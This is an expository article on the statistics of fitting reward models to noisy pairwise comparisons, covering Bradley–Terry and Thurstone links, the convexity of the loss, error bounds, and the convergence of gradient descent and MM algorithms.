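# How many noisy pairwise comparisons it takes to learn a reward model: convexity of the loss, error bounds and their assumptions

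## What is learned from pairwise comparisons, and how is the error measured?

A reward model is a function that assigns each option, such as a chatbot's answer or a short clip of a robot moving, a number for how good it is. One way to build such a model is to ask people for the numbers. Another is to show them two options at a time, ask which is better, and look for rewards that would explain the answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people in some domains gave comparisons more easily than scores. But the answers are noisy, since a rater who sees the same pair twice may answer differently. A single answer also doesn't show how much better the winner was. The statistics literature on how many answers it takes to estimate the rewards, and under what assumptions, goes back to the 1920s.

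Its best-known application today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a reward model to comparisons and then train a language model to produce answers that score well under it. This section covers only the fitting stage.

### Options, features and reward gaps

In the theory, each option has a known feature vector φ, which is a list of d numbers. The reward is linear in φ and equals the inner product θ·φ for some parameter vector θ. The true parameter vector, θ*, is never observed.

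Suppose two features describe a chatbot's answer: the number of the user's requests it fulfils, and its length in hundreds of words. Let θ*=(2,−1), so that each fulfilled request adds 2 to the reward and each hundred words subtracts 1. An answer that fulfils three requests in 100 words has φ=(3,1) and reward 5. A second answer that fulfils two requests in 50 words has φ=(2,0.5) and reward 3.5. The difference vector, the first feature vector minus the second, is x=(1,0.5), and the reward gap is θ*·x=1.5.

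The rater prefers the first option with probability F(θ*·x), where the link function F rises from 0 to 1 as the reward gap θ*·x grows. Swapping the two options turns x into −x, and the two probabilities must add up to one, so F(t)+F(−t)=1 and options of equal reward each win half the time. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) derives this model by assuming that the rater perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks whichever looks better. F is then the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two errors, so choosing an error distribution determines F.

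### Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model

Two choices of F dominate. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people contradict themselves when they repeatedly compare the same two handwriting specimens or lifted weights. He proposed that each specimen evokes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and he chose the spacing of his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest version, his Case V, the fluctuations are independent and equally large for all specimens. F is then the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which gives the Thurstone model.

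The other choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. They gave each option a positive "worth" w and set the probability that option i beats option j to w_i/(w_i+w_j). If the reward is the logarithm of the worth, this is the same as

F(t) = 1/(1+exp(−t)),

the logistic function of the reward gap. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with having proposed the formula first, in 1929, for chess tournaments.

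Bradley was interested in taste tests, and in one of his examples tasters made 372 comparisons among four variants of a product. They preferred variant 2 to variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons. The fitted worths are 0.108 for variant 1 and 0.519 for variant 2, a reward gap of about 1.57, so the model predicts about 116 wins for variant 2. Bradley tested the model against the whole table of results and found no reason to doubt it.

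Each variant in that experiment has its own parameter. In the notation above, option j's feature vector has a one in place j and zeros elsewhere, so x contains a single 1 and a single −1, and d is the number of options. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses this setting. Separate parameters do not help with options that nobody has compared yet, which for a chatbot are nearly all of them. Using general features instead is an old idea. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* entry describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of the worth is a linear function of measured variables, which is the linear reward.

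The choice of link function hardly matters for moderate gaps. Bradley compares it to the choice between logits and probits, and reports that the two models give very similar results in applications. In the running example, the logistic function turns a gap of 1.5 into a probability of about 0.82, while the standard Gaussian turns it into 0.93. Most of that difference is due to scale, since a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.7 gives 0.81. The two curves differ more at large gaps, where the probability that the lower-scored item wins shrinks much faster under the Gaussian.

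### From a language model to a linear reward

The linear reward is connected to a neural network with billions of parameters through the network's last layer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the standard example. The team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that produces word predictions, and trained the rest to output one number per answer. The difference between two such numbers represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one answer to the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

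In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) freeze every layer below the last so that they can analyse the problem. The frozen layers compute the feature map φ, and only the last layer's weights θ are learned. They acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's training could change the lower layers too.

Practice in 2026 is close to this setup but doesn't fully match it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) presents a transformer with the Bradley–Terry loss as the standard recipe, with labels from people, a prompted language model, or both. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the part on top as typically a single linear layer. *OR Else* (2026) keeps the network frozen, as the theory assumes, but adds a small non-linear network with about a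 million parameters on top of the 2,048 features. Practice is also drifting away from scalar scores, and *CDRRM* (2026) reports a shift towards reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. The linear theory applies exactly only where the features stay fixed and the top layer is linear, and is an idealisation elsewhere.

### The loss

Let s_i be +1 if the rater preferred the first option in comparison i and −1 if the rater preferred the second. The negative log-likelihood of a parameter θ over n comparisons is

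ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i log F(s_i θ·x_i).

The maximum likelihood estimator θ̂ minimises ℓ, usually over a bounded set. Zhu and colleagues bound the reward gap by requiring θ to have length at most B and every feature vector to have length at most L. (They write the loss as a sum rather than an average, which doesn't change the minimiser.) The more sharply ℓ curves around its minimum, the more precisely the data determine θ*.

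In the example, the loss on a single comparison under the true parameter is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, if the rater picks the better answer, and about 1.70 if the rater picks the worse one. The two values differ by exactly the reward gap, as always under the Bradley–Terry model. A parameter of zero gives each answer an even chance of being picked, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whichever one the rater picks. If many raters judge this one pair, their average loss is smallest when the predicted gap is 1.5, where it is about 0.48. It stays above zero even under the true parameter because some raters choose the worse answer.

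The formula assumes that the n labels are independent, but in real data sets they often aren't. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, so 36 of them provide less information than 36 separate judgements. The team found that shuffling all the pairs together made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data because of this correlation, so they kept each prompt's pairs in one batch.

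### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward scale, because adding 100 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes the reward as a linear function of the network's last hidden state plus a constant b, which cancels in every difference. Any term that depends only on the prompt also cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. The learned rewards therefore don't show whether two answers are both good or both bad.

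Researchers set the zero point of the rewards by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted the rewards so that answers written by labelers scored zero on average. Christiano and colleagues normalized theirs to zero mean and constant spread. Shah and colleagues required the rewards of all items to sum to zero.

The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward. If the rater's errors have size σ, the probability is F(θ*·x/σ), which stays the same when θ* and σ both double. Thurstone used the size of the fluctuations as his unit of measurement, and Zhu and colleagues set σ=1. A reward of 1.5 therefore means 1.5 units of rater noise. If raters become more careful while their values stay the same, the fitted rewards grow.

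Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, once σ is fixed, comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise are more informative in the limit of infinite data than comparisons without noise. A rater who never errs gives identical answers under θ=(2,−1) and θ=(4,−2), since both put all options in the same order. A noisy rater prefers the first answer in the example 82% of the time under the first θ and 95% of the time under the second, so enough repetitions can distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends very heavily on the precise form of the noise.

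### Noise that depends on the gap, and noise that does not

Under both the Thurstone and the Bradley–Terry model, raters err often on close calls and almost never on obvious ones. A different assumption is that each label flips with the same probability, however obvious the answer. With a flip rate of 18%, the better answer in the example pair has an 82% chance of being preferred, the same as under Bradley–Terry. But the chance is also 82% for a pair with a gap of 0.1, where Bradley–Terry gives 52%, and for a pair with a gap of 10, where it gives more than 99.99%. Because the flip rate doesn't depend on the size of the gap, the scale of the reward again can't be recovered from the labels.

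Agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which assumption is right. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two raters who each independently pick the better answer with probability 0.82 agree about 70% of the time, so the running example is a fairly typical pair by that standard. But they would agree equally often whether the 0.82 came from a narrow gap between the answers or from carelessness. Distinguishing the two would require measuring how agreement changes as the gap widens.

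Both kinds of noise probably occur. When fitting their model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because they expected some human error even at extreme gaps. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, likewise combines Bradley–Terry noise with a fixed chance of a flipped label. Allowing for random answers matters most when a label is surprising. If the model predicts a gap of 8 and the rater disagrees, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is about 8. With 10% random answers, the loss is about 3 and can never be higher, so one careless click affects the estimate much less. The adjusted link function still satisfies F(t)+F(−t)=1, but −log F is no longer convex.

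### Three ways to measure the error

How far θ̂ is from θ* depends on what one wants the reward model for. The first measure needs the data covariance,

Σ = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ,

a d×d matrix that records which directions in feature space the compared pairs cover (the Σ_i on the right is an ordinary sum). The Σ-error is the square root of (θ̂−θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂−θ*). Multiplying this out gives

(θ̂−θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂−θ*) = (1/n) Σ_i ((θ̂−θ*)·x_i)²,

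so the Σ-error is the typical error in the predicted reward gap, as a root mean square over the pairs in the data. As Shah and colleagues note, it is the natural measure for anyone who wants to predict the probability of each outcome in a new comparison, at least if the new pair resembles the old ones.

The Euclidean error is the ordinary distance between θ̂ and θ*. It is the appropriate measure when the weights themselves matter, or when the reward model will score pairs unlike those in the data, as can happen when developers use it to train a policy.

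The third measure is the share of pairs ordered wrongly, the probability that θ̂ and θ* disagree about which option of a randomly drawn pair is better. It suits uses that need only a ranking.

These measures can disagree badly. Take the true parameter (2,−1) and two wrong estimates, (1,1) and (4,−2), which happen to lie equally far from it:

| Estimate | Euclidean error | Σ-error if every compared pair has x=(1,0.5) | Share ordered wrongly if x points in a random direction |
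|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2.24 | 0 | about 40% |
| (4,−2) | 2.24 | 1.5 | 0 |

The estimate (1,1) gives length a positive weight, although the true weight is negative. It still predicts the correct gap of 1.5 for the one kind of pair in the data, so more comparisons of that kind would never reveal the error. The estimate (4,−2) ranks everything correctly, and its only error is overconfidence.

In the third measure, Ge and colleagues count a pair as wrongly ordered when the estimate contradicts the true reward, not when it contradicts a rater's label. Developers usually report disagreement with labels, since labels are all they have. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, but this does not mean they misordered about 30% of pairs. On pairs like the one in the example, even the true reward would match only 82% of the labels.

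## Why is the negative log-likelihood strongly convex, and in which directions?

Label noise shifts the minimum of the loss away from θ*. The shift is small in directions where the loss curves sharply, but can be large in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global one. The function is strictly convex if the line stays above the graph everywhere between the two points, and then it has at most one minimum. Strong convexity also puts a number on the curvature. In the standard definition, which Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019), in *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*, also use, the loss ℓ is strongly convex with constant m > 0 if

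ℓ(θ+Δ) ≥ ℓ(θ) + ∇ℓ(θ)·Δ + (m/2)|Δ|²

for every θ and every step Δ. The first two terms on the right describe the tangent plane at θ, so the loss must rise above each of its tangent planes at least as fast as a fixed parabola. For a smooth function this means that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least m. Plain convexity only requires that no eigenvalue is negative.

The Bradley–Terry loss on a single comparison is log(1+exp(−t)), where t is the predicted gap in favour of the option that won. This function is strictly convex but not strongly convex. Its curvature is always positive but shrinks towards zero as t grows, so no constant m > 0 bounds the curvature from below for all t.

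### The gradient and the Hessian

Let y_i be 1 if the first option won comparison i and 0 if it lost. The logistic function has the convenient derivative F′ = F(1−F). The loss on a comparison with predicted gap t is therefore −log F(t) with slope F(t)−1 if the first option won, and −log F(−t) with slope F(t) if it lost. Both slopes equal F(t)−y, and the chain rule gives

∇ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i (F(θ·x_i) − y_i) x_i.

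Each comparison contributes its difference vector to the gradient, multiplied by the error in the predicted probability. For the pair of chatbot answers with x=(1,0.5), the true parameter θ*=(2,−1) gives the better answer a 0.82 probability of being picked. The contribution is −0.18 times x if the rater picks the better answer and 0.82 times x if the rater picks the worse one. These contributions average out to zero over many raters, so the gradient at θ* consists only of noise.

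Differentiating again removes the labels, because each y_i is a constant:

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i F(θ·x_i)(1−F(θ·x_i)) x_i x_iᵀ.

The matrix x_i x_iᵀ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, in the direction of x_i. A comparison therefore curves the loss only along its own difference vector, by an amount that depends on the predicted gap. Zhu and colleagues reach the same formula from a version with a separate term for each label. The two terms are identical because the two possible losses on a comparison, −log F(t) and −log F(−t), differ by t, and a linear function has no curvature. Since the curvature doesn't depend on the label, anyone with a list of pairs and a guess at θ can compute it before any rater answers.

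The derivation assumes the reward is linear in θ. With a non-linear reward, such as a neural network with trainable lower layers, differentiating the loss twice also produces a term equal to (F − y) times the Hessian of the reward gap. This term depends on the label and can have either sign, so the loss need not be convex.

### How small the curvature can get

The weight F(1−F) is largest when the two options are equally good:

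| Reward gap | Chance that the better option wins | F(1−F) | Comparisons that match the curvature from one pair with gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 5,500 |

The last column assumes difference vectors of the same length and direction. In practice, longer difference vectors often come with larger gaps. Curvature also grows with the square of the length, so a pair with a moderate gap can still be worth comparing.

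To get a guarantee, one needs a limit on how large the gaps can be. If the reward range is R, the smallest possible weight is the curvature constant

γ = 1/(2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)),

which for large R is close to exp(−R). Now take any direction v. Replacing each weight in the Hessian by γ gives

vᵀ∇²ℓ(θ)v ≥ γ · (1/n) Σ_i (x_i·v)² = γ vᵀΣv.

The Hessian is thus at least γΣ. Integrating along the straight line from θ to θ+Δ turns this into

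ℓ(θ+Δ) ≥ ℓ(θ) + ∇ℓ(θ)·Δ + (γ/2) ΔᵀΣΔ,

which is the definition of strong convexity with ΔᵀΣΔ in place of |Δ|². The square root of ΔᵀΣΔ is a semi-norm. It behaves like a length, except that it can be zero for a vector that isn't zero. The loss is strongly convex in this semi-norm, which is also the one that defines the Σ-error, and Zhu and colleagues build their error bound on this inequality. (They leave out the factor ½, as Shah and colleagues do. It belongs there with γ defined as above, but omitting it only changes the numerical constants in later results.)

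The inequality holds only if θ and θ+Δ both lie in a set where the predicted gaps stay within R. Without this restriction, scaling up θ would drive the weights towards zero.

Zhu and colleagues assume that θ has length at most B and that each feature vector has length at most L. A difference vector then has length at most 2L, so R = 2LB. The formula for γ in their lemma has LB, but the proof uses 2LB, which is correct.

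This general bound can be very pessimistic. In the running example, B=2.24 is just large enough for θ*=(2,−1), and L=3.17 is just large enough for the answer with features (3,1). These values give a reward range of about 14 and γ of about 0.0000007. The actual weight of the example pair is 0.149, about 200,000 times larger. Almost all of this difference arises because the bound allows for two answers with opposite feature vectors, which nobody compared. If every compared pair has a difference vector no longer than (1,0.5), the reward gap is at most 2.5 for any θ of length up to B, and γ is 0.070. Anyone with the data knows the difference vectors and can use this better constant.

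Only the reward gaps between compared options matter, and these can all be small even when the rewards in a data set cover a wide range. In *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons*, Fotakis, Kalavasis and Tzamos (2023) assume only that the worths of two compared options never differ by more than a fixed factor. Suppose that factor is 2 and each of ten options in a chain has twice the worth of the one before. The last option then has 512 times the worth of the first, a reward gap of 6.2. But if raters compare only neighbours, every weight at the true parameter is 0.22, close to the maximum.

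### Directions that the data leave flat

Suppose that in every compared pair the first answer fulfils one more request and is a hundred words longer, so every x is (1,1). The parameters (2,−1) and (1,0) both predict a gap of 1, so under either one the first answer wins 73% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether raters value a fulfilled request at 2 and dislike length, or value it at 1 and don't care about length.

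The data covariance in this case is

Σ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]],

with eigenvalue 2 in the direction (1,1) and eigenvalue 0 in the direction (1,−1). At the true parameter the Hessian is 0.197 times Σ. Moving θ along (1,−1) leaves every predicted gap, and hence the loss, exactly as it was. A million more comparisons of this kind would pin down the sum of the two weights ever more precisely without revealing anything about either weight on its own.

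Now suppose that one comparison in a hundred is between two answers of equal length, one of which fulfils an extra request, so that x=(1,0). The two parameters now give different predictions. Under the first, the more helpful answer wins 88% of the time, and under the second, 73%. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ rises from zero to about 0.005, and the loss becomes strictly convex, but its curvature still differs greatly between directions. At θ* the curvature is about 0.0005 in the direction (1,−1) and 0.39 in the direction (1,1), a ratio of roughly 740.

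A strictly convex loss has at most one minimum, but it may have none. If the data contain exactly one comparison with x=(1,0) and the first answer wins it, the loss keeps decreasing as the weight on requests rises and the weight on length drops by the same amount. The estimate therefore ends up at the edge of the bounded set, which also happens when one option wins all its comparisons.

When each option has its own parameter, the loss is flat in one direction whatever the data, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Vojnovic and colleagues restore strong convexity by considering only reward vectors that sum to zero and have entries between −ω and ω. In our notation, the strong convexity constant is then γ times the second-smallest eigenvalue of Σ, with γ computed for the reward range 2ω. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero because it corresponds to the flat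 direction.

Zhu and colleagues also apply the sum-to-zero condition to parameters of general features, where it makes less sense. It would exclude the true parameter (2,−1), whose entries sum to 1. And when every x is (1,1), it leaves only parameters of the form (c,−c), which all predict a gap of zero and so fit the data equally well. The condition that matters is that no parameter in the allowed set has a component in a direction where Σ is zero. It appears in one of their remarks, and it holds automatically if Σ is invertible.

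### What a ridge penalty adds

A common remedy for flat directions is a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)|θ|² to the loss for some λ > 0. The Hessian gains λ times the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is at least λ. The penalised loss is therefore strongly convex in every direction and at every θ, and it has exactly one minimum.

That minimum need not be near θ*. When every x is (1,1), the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The penalty makes the estimate unique by favouring the shortest vector with that sum, a preference that contains no information about what raters want. With λ=0.01 and unlimited data, the estimate is about (0.49,0.49). It predicts the compared pairs almost perfectly, but it gives length a positive weight when the true weight is −1.

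Zhu and colleagues use λ only to measure the error, with Σ+λI in place of Σ, and leave the loss and the estimator unchanged. Since θ̂ and θ* both have length at most B, the squared distance between them is at most 4B², so the extra term λ|θ̂−θ*|² is at most 4λB² whatever the data. Their error bound includes this amount. In a flat direction, the bound therefore relies on the assumption that θ* has length at most B.

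A prior distribution adds curvature in much the same way. Vojnovic and colleagues analyse a method that places a gamma prior with rate β on each option's worth, the exponential of its reward. The prior adds curvature equal to β times the worth, which is at least β·exp(−ω) on their bounded set. It therefore also curves the loss in the direction in which all rewards rise together. They sum the losses over all comparisons, so in the averaged loss used here the prior's curvature is divided by n and shrinks as the data grow.

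### Which other link functions keep the loss convex?

For a general link function, differentiating −log F twice gives the curvature

c(t) = (F′(t)² − F″(t)F(t)) / F(t)².

The Hessian is the average of c(s_i θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ, where s_i is again +1 or −1 depending on who won. The loss is convex for every possible data set exactly when c is never negative, which means that log F is concave. Functions with this property are known as log-concave. *Selecting Penalty Parameters of High-Dimensional M-Estimators using Bootstrapping after Cross-Validation* (2021), a statistics paper on models with yes-or-no outcomes, requires both F and 1−F to be log-concave.<br>

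The two requirements are equivalent under the symmetry assumed here, because 1−F(t)=F(−t). *Selecting Penalty Parameters of High-Dimensional M-Estimators using Bootstrapping after Cross-Validation* also notes that it is enough to check that the density f=F′ is log-concave, and f is often simpler than F. If f is log-concave, f′/f never increases, so f′(u) ≥ (f′(t)/f(t))·f(u) for every u < t. Integrating over u < t gives f(t) ≥ (f′(t)/f(t))·F(t), and multiplying by f(t) gives F′² ≥ F″F. The logistic and Gaussian densities are log-concave, so the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both have convex losses.

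Convexity alone does not guarantee a positive γ. Suppose the difference between the rater's two errors follows a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|t|). This density is log-concave, so −log F is convex. But for negative t, F(t) = ½exp(t), so −log F(t) is a straight line and a label that contradicts the prediction adds no curvature.

Shah and colleagues therefore assume strong log-concavity, meaning that c(t) ≥ γ for some γ > 0 at every gap t within the reward range. Ge and colleagues, who extend the guarantee for the Bradley–Terry model to other links, instead require F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) ≥ γ > 0 for all z. This condition is stricter because it omits the division by F², and F is at most 1.

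If the condition is taken literally, no link function satisfies it. It would require F′/F, the slope of log F, to fall by at least γ with every unit increase in z. The slope would then become negative at some finite z, and F would start decreasing, but a probability of winning cannot decrease as the gap grows.

The theorem still holds because its proof needs the condition only for gaps that can occur. Ge and colleagues assume features between 0 and 1 and non-negative weights that sum to 1, so every gap lies between −1 and 1. On that interval the logistic link meets their condition with γ=0.014. Shah and colleagues' definition gives 0.197 on the same interval, so leaving out the division makes the constant about 14 times smaller than it has to be. With gaps of at most 1, the standard logistic link also implies that no option beats another more than 73% of the time. Describing more reliable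 raters requires a steeper link, which reduces the curvature at the ends of the interval.

### Gaussian noise makes the curvature depend on the label

Under the Thurstone model, the curvature depends on who won:

| Reward gap | Curvature if the better option wins | Curvature if the worse option wins | Average over labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
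| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.0006 |

The gaps are in units of the Gaussian's standard deviation, so a gap of 1 here corresponds to about 1.7 in the logistic table.

Under the Thurstone model, which assumes Gaussian noise, a surprising label adds far more curvature than an expected one. When a prediction is wrong by a large margin t, the Gaussian loss grows roughly like t²/2, whereas the logistic loss grows like t and is almost straight. One mistaken label on an obvious pair therefore affects a Thurstone fit much more than a logistic one. The guarantee has to hold even without surprising labels, so γ comes from the curvature that expected labels add. The simulations by Shah and colleagues use Gaussian noise and rewards between −1 and 1, which gives a reward range of 2 and a γ of 0.11.

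Apart from changes of scale, the logistic function is the only link for which the curvature of the loss does not depend on the label. If −log F(t) and −log F(−t) have the same curvature everywhere, their difference is linear in the gap t. This difference is the log odds of winning, and it is zero at t = 0, so the log odds are proportional to the gap, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

### Links that break convexity

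Cauchy noise, which has much heavier tails than Gaussian noise, gives the link F(t) = ½ + arctan(t)/π. For large negative t this probability shrinks only like 1/|t|, so −log F grows like log|t|, which curves downwards. The curvature c(t) is negative when t is below −0.43. Any label to which the model gave less than a 37% chance therefore contributes negative curvature, and such labels are common.

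*Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) uses the Cauchy link to show that a choice model can have a non-convex likelihood even if it comes from a convex problem and gives every option a positive probability. The paper replaces the likelihood with a criterion that is convex by construction.

Published papers disagree about this link. *Selecting Penalty Parameters of High-Dimensional M-Estimators using Bootstrapping after Cross-Validation* states that the distribution functions of the Cauchy and every Student's t distribution are log-concave. A table in *Revenue Maximization Under Sequential Price Competition* (2025) lists both as neither log-concave nor log-convex. The table is right, because any tail that shrinks like a power of |t| leads to the same logarithmic growth.

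The practical danger is that the loss can have several local minima. Suppose there is a single feature and eleven comparisons. The first option wins ten of them, each with x=0.1, and loses the eleventh, with x=10. Under the Cauchy link, the loss has one local minimum near θ=−0.2 and another near θ=32. A descent algorithm could end at either, so its starting point can determine even whether the feature is estimated to be good or bad.

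Raters who sometimes answer at random cause the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which makes the link 0.05+0.9F(t). The loss is then bounded above, so it can't be convex, because a convex function on the whole line that is bounded above must be constant. The curvature turns negative when a label contradicts a predicted gap of more than 1.47. The example pair's gap of 1.5 is just above this threshold.

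If the chance of an error doesn't depend on the gap, the loss has essentially no curvature. With a flip rate of 18%, each comparison adds 0.20 to the loss if the label agrees with the sign of the predicted gap and 1.71 if it disagrees. The loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, with jumps where a predicted gap changes sign.

Some of these links still give a convex loss when the gaps are small. The Cauchy loss is convex as long as every gap stays below 0.43, and the loss with 10% random answers is convex as long as every gap stays below 1.47. A condition that only has to hold on a bounded interval, like the one Shah and colleagues use, allows such cases.

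### The Hessian as Fisher information

The Hessian also measures how much the labels reveal about θ*. The Fisher information of a comparison is the covariance matrix of its gradient at the true parameter. Under the Bradley–Terry model the gradient is (F−y)x, and y is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability F. The variance of such a flip is F(1−F), so the Fisher information is F(1−F)xxᵀ, exactly the comparison's contribution to the Hessian. For other links the two agree only on average over the labels, and both then equal

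F′² / (F(1−F)) · xxᵀ.

This average is never negative, even for links that break convexity. Under the Cauchy link, at a gap of 1, a label contributes curvature 0.26 if the better option wins and −0.23 if the worse one does. The better option wins 75% of the time, so the average is 0.14. With enough data that cover every direction, the loss therefore curves upwards near θ* and can be non-convex only further away.

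Careless answers reduce the Fisher information, especially when one option is clearly better. If 10% of answers are random, a comparison with a reward gap of 1.5 loses 28% of its information, and one with a gap of 4 loses 77%. At large gaps, nearly all the information comes from how rarely the worse option wins, and random answers account for most of those wins.

For large n, the error θ̂−θ* is approximately Gaussian, with covariance 1/n times the inverse of the average Fisher information. Zhu and colleagues state this for rankings of any number of answers, including pairs. Suppose raters make 10,000 comparisons, 9,900 with x=(1,1) and 100 with x=(1,0). The sum of the two weights then has a standard error of about 0.02, while each weight has a standard error of about 0.31.

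## How quickly does an algorithm reach the minimum of the loss?

When developers fit a reward model to a fixed data set, an algorithm produces a sequence of parameters θ_0, θ_1, θ_2, … that approaches the maximum likelihood estimator θ̂. More computation brings the parameters closer to θ̂, but θ̂ itself approaches the true parameter θ* only as the number of comparisons grows.

### Gradient descent and the condition number

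Gradient descent repeats the step

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇ℓ(θ_t).

The right step size η depends on the loss's maximum curvature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the weight F(1−F) is at most 0.25, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are at most M = 0.25·λmax(Σ), where λmax(Σ) is the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance. With η = 1/M, each step lowers the loss by at least |∇ℓ|²/(2M).

In the other direction, the loss is strongly convex with constant m = γ·λmin(Σ), where γ is the curvature constant. This implies |∇ℓ(θ)|² ≥ 2m(ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ̂)), so the gradient must be steep wherever the loss is far above its minimum. Putting the two inequalities together gives

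ℓ(θ_{t+1}) − ℓ(θ̂) ≤ (1 − m/M)(ℓ(θ_t) − ℓ(θ̂)).

Each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. This is known as linear convergence, because the logarithm of the gap falls along a straight line. The ratio M/m is the condition number κ, and here

κ ≤ 0.25·λmax(Σ) / (γ·λmin(Σ)).

The table shows this bound, and the number of steps that guarantees a millionfold reduction of the gap:

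| λmax(Σ)/λmin(Σ) | κ, reward range 2 | Steps | κ, reward range 4 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 26 | 14 | 189 |
| 10 | 24 | 320 | 142 | 1,950 |
| 398 | 948 | 13,100 | 5,630 | 77,800 |

The last row is the earlier example, in which 99 of every 100 pairs have x=(1,1) and the other has x=(1,0). Increasing the reward range from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of steps by six or seven. Increasing the number of comparisons n with more data of the same kind makes each step take more computation, but doesn't increase the number of steps.

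These are worst-case figures. If the labels in the last row's data occur exactly as often as θ*=(2,−1) predicts, gradient descent starting from zero needs about 3,900 steps instead of 13,100.

### Why a flat direction does no harm, and a nearly flat one does

The argument above used strong convexity only to show that a high loss implies a steep gradient. One can assume this directly. A loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant μ > 0 if

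½|∇ℓ(θ)|² ≥ μ(ℓ(θ) − ℓ_min)

for every θ, where ℓ_min is the minimum value. The inequality allows many minimisers, as long as they all have the same loss. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, credit Boris Polyak with using it in 1963 to prove linear convergence, and show that it is weaker than most of the conditions that later authors proposed for the same purpose.

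They also show that the logistic loss satisfies it on any closed and bounded set, even if some directions are flat. In the notation used here, μ is γ times the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ. (The derivation requires the square of the data matrix's smallest non-zero singular value, but they write the value without the square.) The rate holds only while the iterates stay bounded, and they do not when the loss has no finite minimiser on the data.

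If every x is (1,1), for example, the gradient always points along (1,1), so gradient descent never moves in the flat direction (1,−1). The only non-zero eigenvalue of Σ is 2, so the ratio of the largest non-zero eigenvalue to the smallest is 1, and 26 steps are enough for a reward range of 2. The algorithm ends at (0.5,0.5) if it starts from (0,0) and at (3.5,−2.5) if it starts from (3,−3), and both endpoints have the minimum loss.

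Adding the one pair in a hundred with x=(1,0) makes θ* identifiable but raises the number of steps guaranteed to suffice from 26 to 13,100. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches about (0.51,0.49) in three steps, where the loss is 0.5817, compared with a minimum of 0.5800. Someone watching the loss might well stop there, even though the weight on length is positive and its true value is −1. That weight takes about 250 steps to turn negative.

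### MM algorithms

When each option has its own parameter, there is a classical algorithm that needs no step size. Zermelo described it along with the model. It repeatedly sets the worth of option i to

w_i ← W_i / Σ_j [n_ij/(w_i + w_j)],

where W_i is the number of comparisons that option i won and n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j.

Zermelo's algorithm is a minorisation–maximisation (MM) algorithm, though "majorisation–minimisation" is a better description for a loss. Each step replaces the loss with a simpler function that equals it at the current parameter and lies above it everywhere else, then minimises that function, so the loss never rises. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the term log(w_i+w_j) depends jointly on two worths. A logarithm lies below its tangent lines, so replacing this term with its tangent gives an upper bound in which each worth appears separately. Minimising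 that bound gives Zermelo's update. Gradient descent with η = 1/M works the same way, with a parabola as the upper bound.

Vojnovic and colleagues prove that Zermelo's algorithm converges linearly, at a rate that depends on the comparison graph. Let D be the number of comparisons that involve the option compared most often. Let a be the graph's algebraic connectivity, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of nΣ and is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. They show that M is at most D/(2n), and their strong convexity constant from the previous section equals γa/n. The condition number is therefore at most D/(2γa), and the loss gets within ε of its minimum after on the order of (D/a)·log(1/ε) steps.

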